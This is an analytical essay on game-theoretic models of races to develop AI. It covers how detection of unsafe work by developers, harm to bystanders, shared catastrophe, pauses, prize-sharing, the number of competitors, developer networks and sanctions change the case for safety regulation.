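Han and colleagues report that when the disaster probability is small or intermediate, social welfare in a long race falls as monitoring increases. At a disaster probability of 20%, unsafe work spreads if there is no detection, and each developer earns 1.6 per round. With 50% detection, safe work spreads and each developer earns 1, although two unsafe developers would each earn 1.2. Reducing detection would return the race to the innovation zone.

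Raising detection to 80% would also remove the dilemma, but by reducing the payoff from unsafe work. Two unsafe developers would then get only 0.58 each, so they would do better as a group if both chose safety. They would still get 1 each, compared with 1.6 when nobody was checking. Han and colleagues note that strong monitoring moves a long race into the compliance zone but lowers welfare. A race may therefore be in the compliance zone because the regulator has made unsafe work unprofitable, rather than because unsafe work is especially dangerous.

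Han and colleagues find that when the disaster probability is intermediate and detection is already low, reducing detection further increases both unsafe work and welfare but does not fully remove the dilemma. Once detection reaches zero, the regulator would have to encourage risk in some other way.

When the disaster probability is high, they find that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest welfare. A little detection helps keep unsafe developers from spreading. When detection is certain, however, a conditionally safe developer that retaliates earns nothing, just like its unsafe rival, so its advantage over that rival shrinks. The effect seems slight. At a disaster probability of 80% and β = 0.1, the population is calculated to be unsafe less than 1% of the time, whether detection is at zero, 50% or 100%. A regulator would have little reason to search for the best level of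 monitoring in such a race.

The penalty for being caught matters as much as the chance of it. In the harsher version of the model, a caught developer also loses income in later rounds. This makes no difference in a short race but a large difference in a long one. If the loss lasts for a substantial part of the race, the result is the same as if unsafe work were caught in every round. A regulator who can impose lasting penalties could therefore deter unsafe work with occasional inspections, but could also accidentally suppress unsafe work that would have benefited developers.

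Unsafe work in a long race brings a narrower gain than the word "innovation" suggests. The market is worth 4 per round however fast anyone works, and the prize is negligible, so speed only moves revenue between developers. Two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones only by the 1 unit each saves on precautions, minus their losses from disasters and detection.

The size of the supposed excess of caution therefore depends heavily on what precautions cost. In the standard example, they consume half of two safe developers' revenue. If they consumed a tenth, the collective threshold without detection would fall from 50% to 10% and the threshold for conditional safety from 25% to 5%, leaving much less risk-taking for a regulator to promote. The two thresholds also fall, to 25% and 12.5%, if market income stops when the race ends and developers care about their total earnings, because an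 unsafe pair has fewer rounds in which to earn.

Han and colleagues do not claim that faster work makes the market larger, but the model could include this effect by letting b rise with speed. A regulator would then have a stronger reason to encourage risk. Without this effect, the long-race advice means that developers sometimes spend more on precautions than the precautions are worth to them.

### The horizon is not a calendar

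The regimes that the original paper calls "early" and "late" are different races, not stages of one race. The horizon W is a parameter fixed before the race begins, and it doesn't count down as developers advance. Han points out that the model makes no assumption about how long it takes to dominate a field.

In the version where W is an average, the chance of another round is constant, so the expected number of remaining rounds does not fall as the race goes on. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, language models play the small race from Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. It lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, and the players are not told its length in advance. Once the guaranteed rounds are over, a race that is still going will last another five rounds on average, whether six rounds have passed or sixteen. Similarly, developers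 in the hundredth round of a race with an average of 100 rounds are no nearer to the finish, on average, than when they started. A regulator cannot use this model to decide to be lenient at first and strict near the end, because no one can tell when the end is near. Models in which dates or stages matter need to represent time differently.

Whether a race is short or long depends on how the prize compares with everything developers can earn before they reach it, not on the number of rounds. If each round covered half as much work, the race would take twice as many rounds, but market income and safety costs per round would halve, so the race would be essentially the same. In the standard example without detection, the thresholds cross when the prize is worth about 27% of total market revenue over the race. A 100-round race with a prize of 100 has nearly the same thresholds as the 10,000-round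 race in the first table, and a million-round race with a prize of 100 million has nearly the same thresholds as the 100-round race in that table.

This complicates the researchers' advice to general readers. In The Conversation, they distinguish "AI sprints" from "AI marathons" and say that regulators should find out how long different races are likely to last, and that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. The last claim holds only if the prizes and markets are comparable. Han's example of a distant goal is an AI that can do anything humans can. If such an AI would bring lasting dominance over many industries, the prize could exceed all the income earned along the way, and the contest would count as a short race in the model however many years it took.

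The length of a race may also change in ways the model leaves out. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery of unsafe work could slow development and lengthen the race, and that public trust in AI and talk about how close the goal is could affect the outcome. They add that general AI would probably require solving several problems, each with its own race and timescale. A company could then be in a short race for one component and a long race for another, with different thresholds in each.

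For a regulator, misjudging the length of the race can matter as much as misjudging the risk. Suppose the probability of disaster is 40%, nobody detects unsafe work, and the prize is 10,000. In a race of 1,000 rounds, the model with conditionally safe developers supports promoting safety. At 10,000 rounds, unsafe work spreads and is also slightly better for the developers, so the model supports leaving them alone. At a million rounds, it supports promoting risk, provided that conditionally safe developers can retaliate without risking disaster themselves.

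## What changes when a disaster harms people outside the race?

The advice to leave risk-taking alone, or even promote it, depends on how social welfare is defined. The race model counts only the developers' average payoff. If an unsafe product ruins its developer and injures a million users, social welfare falls only by the developer's lost gains. Han and colleagues write that AI should benefit "interested users in society" as well as developers, but their model gives users no payoff.

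Leaving users out also ignores some benefits, since people may gain from AI products, and sooner if developers work faster. But the payoffs include part of customers' gains through developers' revenue, while they leave out bystanders' losses entirely.

### When a rival shares the disaster

Han and colleagues acknowledge that a disaster could affect other developers or society as a whole, but their extension for shared risk covers only other developers. When an unsafe developer has a disaster, its safe rival loses a fraction γ of its own payoff. A safe developer that faces an unsafe one therefore gets (1 − γ × p_r) × SU per round instead of SU.

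In a short race this makes almost no difference, because the safe developer has already lost the prize. In the standard example, it earns only 0.6 per round from the market. At a disaster probability of 60%, losing all of that in a disaster (γ = 1) would reduce its payoff by an average of 0.36 per round, while its share of the prize would have been worth 50. The thresholds stay at 33% and 78%, and Han and colleagues conclude that their results hold for both collective and personal disasters.

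That conclusion is limited. The collective threshold compares two safe developers, who never cause a disaster, with two unsafe ones, whose payoffs are the same with or without the extension, so γ cannot change it in any race. The model also assumes that an unsafe developer is equally likely to lose everything whether its rival is safe or unsafe. If instead each unsafe developer could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, two unsafe developers would keep their gains with probability (1 − p_r)², and the collective threshold in a short race would fall to 1 − 1/√s, or 18% for a speed advantage of 1.5.

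In a long race, sharing the disaster raises the thresholds for both always safe work and conditional safety. Without detection, the threshold for always safe work rises from 64% to 74% as γ goes from 0 to 1. A disaster that also harms a careful rival removes part of the advantage the rival gained by being careful.

### Counting the harm to bystanders

The payoff formulas can include people outside the race with one more term. The following is a calculation, not a result that Han and colleagues report. Suppose that for each unsafe developer, a disaster costs outsiders h times what a safe developer gets as its half of the prize, with both amounts averaged per round. Ignoring market income, two safe developers then produce more value than two unsafe ones when

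1 > (1 − p_r) × s − p_r × h,

which rearranges to

p_r > (s − 1) / (s + h).

With h at zero, this is the original collective threshold. The selection threshold does not move, because developers do not bear the external harm and go on imitating each other as before. If each unsafe developer had to pay for the harm, the selection threshold would become (3s − 1) / (3s + 2h). For a speed advantage of 1.5, the thresholds are:

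| External harm (h) | Mutual safety is better above | Safe work spreads above | Safe work spreads above, if developers pay for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 78% | 78% |
| 1 | 20% | 78% | 54% |
| 10 | 4% | 78% | 14% |

In a race for a prize of 10,000, an h of 1 means a total harm to outsiders of about 3,300 for each unsafe developer, which is not an extreme assumption. At an h of 10, the innovation zone nearly disappears, and a rule promoting safety would raise welfare at almost any risk up to 78%. Making developers pay for the harm would shrink the dilemma zone but not eliminate it, because the winner still takes the whole prize.

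The formula also shows how much harm to outsiders would justify a safety rule when the risk is known. At a 20% risk, a rule lowers each developer's payoff by about 11 per round, so it is justified if a disaster would do outsiders more than about 53 in harm per round for each developer. At a 1% risk, the harm would have to exceed about 49. A regulator could reasonably expect harm on that scale from a weapons system but not from a program that recommends films.

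Success can also benefit outsiders, so the external harm should be compared with everything society gains from success. If outsiders gain nine times as much from the prize as the developers do, an h of 10 has the effect that an h of 1 had before, and the collective threshold returns to 20%. This analysis assumes that finishing earlier is valuable in itself. Otherwise, the collective threshold is below 1% even without external harm.

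In a very long race, the prize is negligible and the comparison is with market income. Let H be the external harm per round for each unsafe developer, in the same units as that income. Without detection, two safe developers get 1 each and two unsafe ones get 2 each before any disaster, so mutual safety is better when

p_r > 1 / (2 + H).

With no external harm (H = 0), safe work is collectively better only when the risk of disaster is above 50%, but conditional safety spreads once the risk is above 25%. Han and colleagues would have a regulator promote risk-taking in races between those two figures. At an H of 2, the collective threshold falls to 25%, so no such races remain. Each developer's gross market share is also 2 per round, so the case for promoting risk disappears once the harm to outsiders equals a developer's entire revenue from the race. At higher values of H the usual dilemma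 returns, and at an H of 8, unsafe work spreads at risks between 10% and 25% although safe work would be better.

When detection makes developers too cautious, external harm reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At a detection probability of 50%, always working safely spreads at any level of risk. The collective threshold falls from 33% to 14% at an H of 2 and to 5% at an H of 8, so in some races a little more risk would still be worthwhile.

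The warning that safety rules can be detrimental therefore holds for developers' earnings. To judge whether it also holds for society, a regulator would need to estimate the harm to people outside the race, as well as the risk and the speed advantage. If a failure would hurt hardly anyone but the developer, the original thresholds are a reasonable guide.

A developer in the race model loses all its gains in a disaster, so it would have nothing left to pay for the harm with. A regulator would have to collect the money beforehand.

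### Why a bigger shared disaster may not deter anyone

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a disaster that ruins everyone in the race, including those who held back. Two players, which could be countries or companies, compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their expected payoffs are:

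Leader: (1 − f) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: f × π × V − (1 − π) × D

Here V is the value of the prize, f is the follower's share of it, π is the probability that the system is safe, D is each player's loss in a disaster, and I is the leader's investment.

Tan derives two thresholds for the prize. Above the preemption threshold, a player would rather lead than follow. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect this threshold. If the winner takes everything (f = 0), the preemption threshold is I/π. Above the survival threshold, (I + (1 − π) × D)/π, leading has a positive expected value. This threshold rises with the size of the disaster. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where players race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

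Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, each player loses 100 in a disaster and the investment is 10. The preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. With a prize of 25, the leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower to lose 20, so each player would rather lead. If each player lost 1,000 in a disaster instead, the survival threshold would rise to 262.5 but the preemption threshold would stay at 12.5. Tan concludes that a worse disaster only widens the range of prizes for which racing is ruinous and does not deter the race.

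He compares this outcome with the choice of a social planner who adds up both players' payoffs. The planner counts the loss from disaster twice and would not deploy for a prize below 62.5. This planner still ignores everyone except the two players. Counting harm to outsiders would raise the threshold by 25 for every 100 of harm.

The comparison between leading and following leaves out a third possibility, that nobody deploys. Both players would then get zero, which is better than losing 10. With a prize of 25, a player that was sure its rival would wait should also wait, so this is a coordination game in which racing is only one of the stable outcomes. Tan justifies the omission by arguing that the race is already under way and that each player must take its rival's acceleration as given.

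His own discussion of nuclear deterrence shows how much that assumption matters. In a nuclear standoff, a country that does not strike first survives, so he sets the payoff from waiting at roughly zero. The threshold for a first strike then rises as war becomes more destructive, following the same formula as the survival threshold in the AI race. The size of a disaster can therefore deter players if holding back would prevent it, but not if the rival will cause it anyway.

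The loss cancels only if the disaster is also equally likely whoever deploys. Tan drops this condition to study players who believe they are more careful than their rivals. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%. In the example, its preemption threshold falls from 12.5 to zero, so it would deploy for any prize, however small. A larger disaster makes such a player hurry more. By the same reasoning, a player who thought its rival was more careful would hold back, and would do so more as the disaster grew.

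Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that humanity survives, would fail to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In his formula, this holds for a warning that changes only the players' estimate of D. A warning that lowered both players' estimate of π from 80% to 40% would double the preemption threshold, to 25. That might not stop a race for a large prize, but players would not ignore it entirely.

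Tan proposes two remedies. In the first, a regulator makes the leader post collateral before deployment. Tan calculates that the collateral must equal 2D, or 200 in the example, to raise the preemption threshold to the planner's 62.5. He concedes that nobody could post twice the damage of global ruin and suggests the rule mainly for disasters that are severe but survivable. The required amount also depends on what triggers its loss. In Tan's formula, the leader loses the collateral only if there is a disaster, but in his description, the leader loses it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not a disaster follows. The second arrangement would need far less money, because losing 40 for sure would deter the leader as much as a 20% chance of losing 200.

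The other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower in the example received 40% of it, the preemption threshold would again be 62.5, and with an equal split neither player would gain by going first. Tan suggests doing this through windfall clauses, which are agreements to redistribute exceptional profits from AI.

### When would a pause serve a state's own interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also assume that a catastrophe would harm both sides, but find that self-interest can favour a moratorium. Their preprint models two states that could build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its work fully safe. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. They express the harm from losing control relative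 to the value of a safe win, and allow the harm to be larger.

A simplified version, with illustrative payoffs rather than Roussel and colleagues' own formulas, shows how their result fits with Tan's. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and each state loses C in a catastrophe. Two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win, and a state that races always beats one that pauses.

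| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.5 | −0.15 × C |
| **Race** | 0.85 − 0.15 × C | 0.425 − 0.15 × C |

If the rival races, the catastrophe term is the same in both rows, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. This is Tan's cancellation. If the rival pauses, the term appears only in the lower row, and pausing is better once C exceeds about 2.3. A larger catastrophe also reduces how much a state must trust its rival before pausing. At a C of 3, a state should pause only if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will too. At a C of 10, it needs to be only 27% confident.

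Roussel and colleagues go beyond this simplified game by allowing that a state that pauses may still win. The pause is temporary, and a state with a large lead might stay ahead. If the pausing state wins, it does so safely, so pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe even when the rival races. If a pausing state in the illustration had a 25% chance of beating a racing rival, it would do better to pause against that rival once C exceeded about 4.7. A high enough cost can therefore make pausing the best choice for both states, whatever the other does.

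Depending on the values they choose, Roussel and colleagues find that both states pause, that both race, that either outcome is stable, or that the leading state pauses while the other races. Pausing becomes easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller and when states are less certain of what it would take to build superintelligence. The main differences from Tan's model are these:

| Assumption | Tan | Roussel and colleagues |
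|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | Absent from the comparison | A possible stable outcome |
| Effect of one side's restraint on the risk | None, because the rival deploys anyway | Lower risk if the restrained side may still win |
| What the loser gets | Usually almost nothing | Anything from nothing to as much as the winner |
| Effect of a costlier disaster on behaviour | None, if both sides are equally careful | Pausing becomes more attractive |

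Tan's assumptions better describe a government that is convinced its rival will deploy within weeks and that it can do nothing about it. If governments still have time to negotiate and can check what the other is doing, there is no good reason to leave mutual restraint out of the comparison. Tan himself expects reliable monitoring to calm the race if it shows that the rival is far from being able to deploy, but to set off a sprint if the rival is close.

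Whether states see the cost as high enough is an empirical question. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but argue that perceptions are changing. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and a YouGov poll from the same year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This is indirect evidence, because the model depends on what governments believe and the poll surveyed the public. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter and has since called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

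Their variables do not include losses from delay, although saving time is almost the whole benefit of unsafe work in Han and colleagues' short race. Including these losses would make a pause less attractive. The payoffs also cover only the two competing states, so the harm a catastrophe would do to a third country does not affect their decision. Counting that harm would strengthen the global case for a moratorium but give neither competitor a further reason to accept one.

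### A remedy without a world government

Tan's remedies need an authority that can compel the players, and no such authority exists for a race between countries. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a voluntary scheme based on Tan's model. An intermediary finds AI companies that would gain from sharing computing power, data or research results, and arranges the deals. Cooperation speeds up the race, so the intermediary charges a fee equal to the expected damage from the acceleration. This is a Pigouvian tax, a charge for harm imposed on others. The intermediary spends the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. As systems become safer, the survival threshold falls towards the preemption threshold, until the suicide region closes.

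Kapelko proves that this happens in finite time under certain conditions, one of which is that the research improves safety without making AI much more capable. If too much of the money speeds up the race, arranging more deals makes matters worse.

The fee is another weak point, because it grows with the size of the disaster and companies will take part only if it is less than they gain from the deal. Suppose safety research lasts five years, the learning rate in Kapelko's safety formula is 20% a year and the value of the prize grows by 50% a year. By his formula, the fee would then exceed the companies' gain once the damage to each company was more than about seven times the prize. For a disaster that could end civilisation, the intermediary would have to charge less than the damage or lose its customers.

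The proof also assumes that the follower gets some of the prize. If the winner takes everything, the suicide region exists whenever there is any chance of disaster, and no finite amount of research eliminates it. Kapelko's scheme would therefore need prize-sharing to work in the race that Tan considers most dangerous.

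## Do more competitors, or unequal ones, make rules more necessary?

The races described so far have two competitors with equal resources. In most models of a short race, adding competitors strengthens the case for a safety rule. Unequal resources can strengthen or weaken it, depending on whether the leading developer is far enough ahead to win without skimping on safety.

### Why a team's caution counts for less in a crowd

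In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

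A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The enmity e runs from 0, where nobody minds who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on skipping precautions.

To find the equilibrium, Armstrong and colleagues look for a safety level that no team would want to reduce slightly. Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth e times the safety level more than letting a rival win. The cut also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/N among N teams. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is

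µ / (e × N),

and teams are completely safe if this is 1 or more. An extra team doesn't change how much a cut improves the chance of winning. It makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level q, the second team would have to lower its own safety below q − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than q − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × q. The second team therefore does not try to overtake if q is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses the highest safety level within that limit. With a big enough margin, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

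The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' model to a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1. The entries are calculated disaster probabilities.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

Complete safety would give the teams their highest combined payoff, so a perfectly enforced rule could eliminate each risk entirely. The number of teams strongly affects the risk, while knowledge of capabilities matters mainly when there are few teams. Reducing enmity also helps. With five teams, halving it lowers the risk to between 20% and 45%, depending on what the teams know.

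More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only a weak team takes risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once µ passes about 3.8, but the risk is only about 5% by then.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, a result they call surprising. But those teams choose a safety level only once and have no agreement to protect. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that watch each other and can hold back over time. Secrecy makes that restraint harder to sustain, because the longer a firm can keep a new capability internal, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to stop holding back. Armstrong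 and colleagues also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

### One corner-cutter is enough

Han and colleagues extend their race model to N developers competing for one prize. In a short race, the collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed advantage of unsafe work. If all developers behave the same way, they share the prize equally, so N cancels out of the comparison.

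The selection threshold rises to

1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

The sum H_N comes from the risk-dominance test, which now covers every possible mixture of safe and unsafe developers. A safe developer gets 1/N of the prize, but only if all the others are safe too. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize if it is the only unsafe one, half if there are two, a third if there are three, and so on. Adding up these shares gives H_N.

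The table below gives the thresholds for a speed advantage of 1.5. The third column, an additional calculation from the same payoffs, uses 1 − 1/(N × s) to give the disaster probability above which no developer gains by being the first to cut corners.

| Developers | Mutual safety is better above | Mutual safety is stable above | Safe work spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 78% |
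| 3 | 33% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 87% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 93% | 98% |

Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, who then wins the race. If 90% of developers are safe, the chance that all of a developer's rivals are safe is 90% with one rival, 66% with four, and 39% with nine.

Having more competitors also makes it harder to rely on trust. When the probability of disaster is 90%, a developer with one rival needs to be only 17% confident that the rival will work safely before it prefers to do the same. By the same calculation, a developer with four rivals must be about 88% confident in each of them. With ten developers, the race is a prisoner's dilemma even at this level of risk, so no amount of confidence is enough.

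The collective threshold stays the same as developers are added only because each unsafe developer's disaster ruins no one else. If each unsafe developer could independently cause a disaster that ruined every developer, the threshold would fall from 18% with two developers to 8% with five and 4% with ten. The dilemma zone would then widen at both ends.

In a long race, adding developers instead widens the range of disaster probabilities in which promoting risk is collectively better in the model. Han and colleagues keep the market the same size, so five safe developers must pay for five sets of precautions out of the same revenue that two would share. Suppose the market is worth 6 per round, precautions cost each developer 1, and nobody detects unsafe work. Conditional safety then spreads above a disaster probability of 17%, whether there are two developers or five. But mutual safety is collectively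 better only above 33% with two developers, and only above 83% with five. The range for promoting risk therefore grows from 17–33% to 17–83%.

That is a weak basis for policy, because the range vanishes if conditionally safe developers bear the risk of their own unsafe rounds, as it does with two developers. It would also shrink if developers shared the cost of safety research instead of each paying for their own.

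### Does the result survive in a different kind of model?

In Gan's (2026) working paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, instead of imitating others or choosing between two fixed behaviours. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going more slowly leaves more time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

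Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay. The required reduction rises with the number of laboratories, because each one takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from whom it can take the prize.

| Laboratories | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
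|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

The row for three laboratories is an assumption. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the competition until three laboratories choose to spend 50%. The other two rows are the model's resulting predictions.

These figures also assume that, at a given pace, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three laboratories, and each laboratory may slow down as more join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

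### When developers compete in networks

In the original race model, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. Cimpeanu and colleagues asked whether rules would be less necessary if some developers had many more competitors than others. They simulated always safe and always unsafe developers on several kinds of network, in which each developer races only its neighbours and copies only them:

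- a complete graph of 100 developers, in which everyone competes with everyone;
- a square lattice of 1,024 developers, each with four neighbours;
- two kinds of scale-free network with 1,000 developers, in which most have a few links and a few, the hubs, have very many. The average is four. In one kind, a developer's rivals are also often rivals of each other.

Cimpeanu and colleagues used the standard prize, market and safety cost, and ran each scale-free setting 25 times on each of ten networks. The lattice and a version of it with eight neighbours gave almost the same results as the complete graph. Scale-free networks reduced unsafe behaviour across most of the short-race dilemma zone, especially when they were clustered, with rivals linked to each other. There was little improvement at the low-risk end of the zone and the most towards the top. At disaster probabilities of 50% and 65%,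 clustered networks did clearly better than the other scale-free kind. They conclude that uneven networks reduce the need for rules in a short race but do not remove it.

In long races, developers in scale-free networks took more of the risks that would benefit them, so there was less need to promote such risk-taking. But some also worked unsafely at levels of risk where developers would have done better if everyone had worked safely.

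The two-developer payoffs for a short race at 60% risk show how a hub, a developer with many rivals, can spread safe behaviour. Per round, a safe developer earns 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 61 against a safe rival and 30.8 against an unsafe one. A safe hub with 20 rivals, only five of them safe, earns about 264 in total. An unsafe developer with four rivals can earn at most 244, so the hub's rivals tend to copy the hub. As they do, its total climbs towards 1,020, which strengthens its position. An unsafe hub also starts with an advantage, but its position weakens as its rivals copy it, because its total falls towards 616.

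These results depend on adding up a developer's payoffs from every race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's total by its number of links, the benefit of scale-free networks almost disappeared. Adding the payoffs makes much more sense for a company that competes in 20 separate markets, each with its own prize, than for a large laboratory that competes with 20 rivals for a single prize.

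### Can a regulator work through a few developers?

If neighbours copy hubs, a regulator might need to control only the hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by making some developers always safe, starting with those with the most links. In a short race with a 50% disaster probability, unsafe behaviour fell sharply as they converted the hubs. Converting developers with a medium number of links brought smaller gains, which soon levelled off. At a 10% disaster probability, where developers do better if all are unsafe, the same policy reduced unsafe behaviour more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues see this as an advantage for a regulator who doesn't know the risk, since controlling a few hubs does much good when the risk is high and little harm when it is low.

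In a long race, making only the most connected of 1,000 developers safe was usually enough to convert the whole population to safe behaviour. This happened both at a 30% disaster probability, where safety was collectively better, and at 10%, where it was not. However, the 60% detection probability in these runs already made safe work more profitable, so the result is less remarkable than it sounds.

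The policy has limits even within the model. In a complete graph, making 10% of all developers always safe hardly affected the rest. In a short race, Cimpeanu and colleagues also made a random 10% of the hubs always safe and either sped them up or gave them so much money that their neighbours would always copy them. Both measures brought only slight improvements.

Gan finds a similar weakness among three laboratories that respond to each other's incentives. If one of them cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all three, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three make the same cut. One laboratory's restraint therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

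### A leader that is both safe and first

In the race model, all developers are equally fast when they work safely, so a developer can get ahead only by skipping safety precautions. Real companies also differ in money, computing power and talent, so a well-funded one could be the most careful and still be the fastest.

A calculation with the short-race payoffs shows how this changes the problem. Suppose the leader is 30% faster than the laggard when both work the same way, unsafe work makes either of them 1.5 times as fast, and the disaster probability is 60%. If both are safe, the leader wins a prize worth 130 per round and the laggard gets less than 1 from the market. The leader prefers to stay safe in this case, because cutting corners would let it finish sooner but reduce its expected prize to 78. The laggard, however, can overtake a safe leader by cutting corners and expect to earn about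 61, and the leader's best response is then to cut corners too.

Both therefore end up unsafe, but the incentive to cut corners starts with the laggard. Against a safe rival, this laggard would gain about 60 per round by cutting corners, compared with 10 for each developer in an equal race. A rule that kept the laggard safe would be enough, because the leader would then choose to stay safe. Regulating the laggard is nearly the opposite of targeting the best-connected developers.

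A higher risk doesn't lead to stable behaviour. At 90%, the laggard still cuts corners if the leader is safe, and the leader then cuts corners too. The laggard can no longer win, so it does better by returning to safe work. The leader then becomes safe again, and the cycle restarts.

A larger lead solves the problem. If the leader is twice as fast as the laggard, the laggard can't win even if shortcuts make it 1.5 times as fast as before. The leader's only reason to cut corners is then to finish sooner, which is worth the risk only if the probability of disaster is below 33%. The collective threshold is also 33%, so the dilemma zone disappears. A regulator might still need a rule to protect people outside the race.

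In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, a larger margin likewise makes the winner safer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the smallest advantage guarantees victory when there is almost no uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, but the laggard's chance of winning grows as uncertainty increases. A leader may therefore need a larger margin to be secure than a simple comparison of speeds suggests.

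Lagging participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han made unsafe choices, which is consistent with this. But all participants had the same resources, and those in front had usually got there through earlier unsafe choices, so the experiment can't show how a leader with better resources would behave.

### Which of these races resembles the frontier?

A few large laboratories build the most capable AI systems, and they compete for many of the same customers. Their situation is closer to the model of a race with N developers than to the model of a scale-free network of 1,000. With three to six equal competitors and a speed advantage of 1.5, safe work would spread without rules only if the probability of disaster were above 88% to 95%.

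The network results may be more relevant to the wider industry, where many smaller companies build products and a few large ones supply several markets. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite evidence that networks of companies and researchers are very uneven, but accept that nobody can be sure what the network of AI developers looks like. They also assume that developers copy only their direct competitors. A small company might well adopt a large laboratory's safety practices without competing with it, and the simulations don't cover that case.

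Frontier laboratories are also unequal, so the size of the lead matters as well as the number of competitors. The lead is hard to observe because companies may have internal systems more capable than those they have released. If the lead is small, a rule that does not cover the laggards could fail even if the leader fully complies.

A regulator could also try to reduce the number of competitors. Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to do this is to encourage teams to merge. In the race model, a single developer has no dilemma zone, since the selection threshold for N = 1 equals the collective threshold. Gan describes a way to get a similar effect without a merger. If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan acknowledges that real publication falls short of this, because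 laboratories release findings late, keep some private, and can't stop foreign rivals from using the rest.

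## Which works better: sanctions, rewards or binding pledges?

Losing sales income does little to deter an unsafe developer in a short race. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, Han and colleagues therefore study incentives that developers use to change each other's speed. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. It can also speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Either takes effort, which slows the developer itself. Han and colleagues later added the option of pledging to work safely, with punishment only for developers that break their pledge.

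Both studies use the standard short race. At the speed advantage of 1.5 used in all the examples here, this race's dilemma zone covers disaster probabilities from 33% to 78%.

### Slowing down an unsafe rival

A punisher always works safely. If its rival works unsafely, the punisher reduces the rival's speed by a fixed amount from the next round onwards and loses some speed itself. In the simplest case, both lose the same amount, a. If a is 0.75, the unsafe developer slows from 1.5 steps per round to 0.75, and the punisher slows from 1 to 0.25. The unsafe developer still wins, but it takes about 132 rounds instead of 67, so its prize averages 76 per round instead of 150.

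The risk-dominance test shows how much this helps. A punisher earns half the prize against another punisher and nothing against an unsafe rival. An unsafe developer earns the whole prize against a punisher, at a speed of s − a, and half the prize against another unsafe developer, at a speed of s. If a is less than s, punishers therefore pass the test when 1/2 > (1 − p_r) × (s − a + s/2), or approximately

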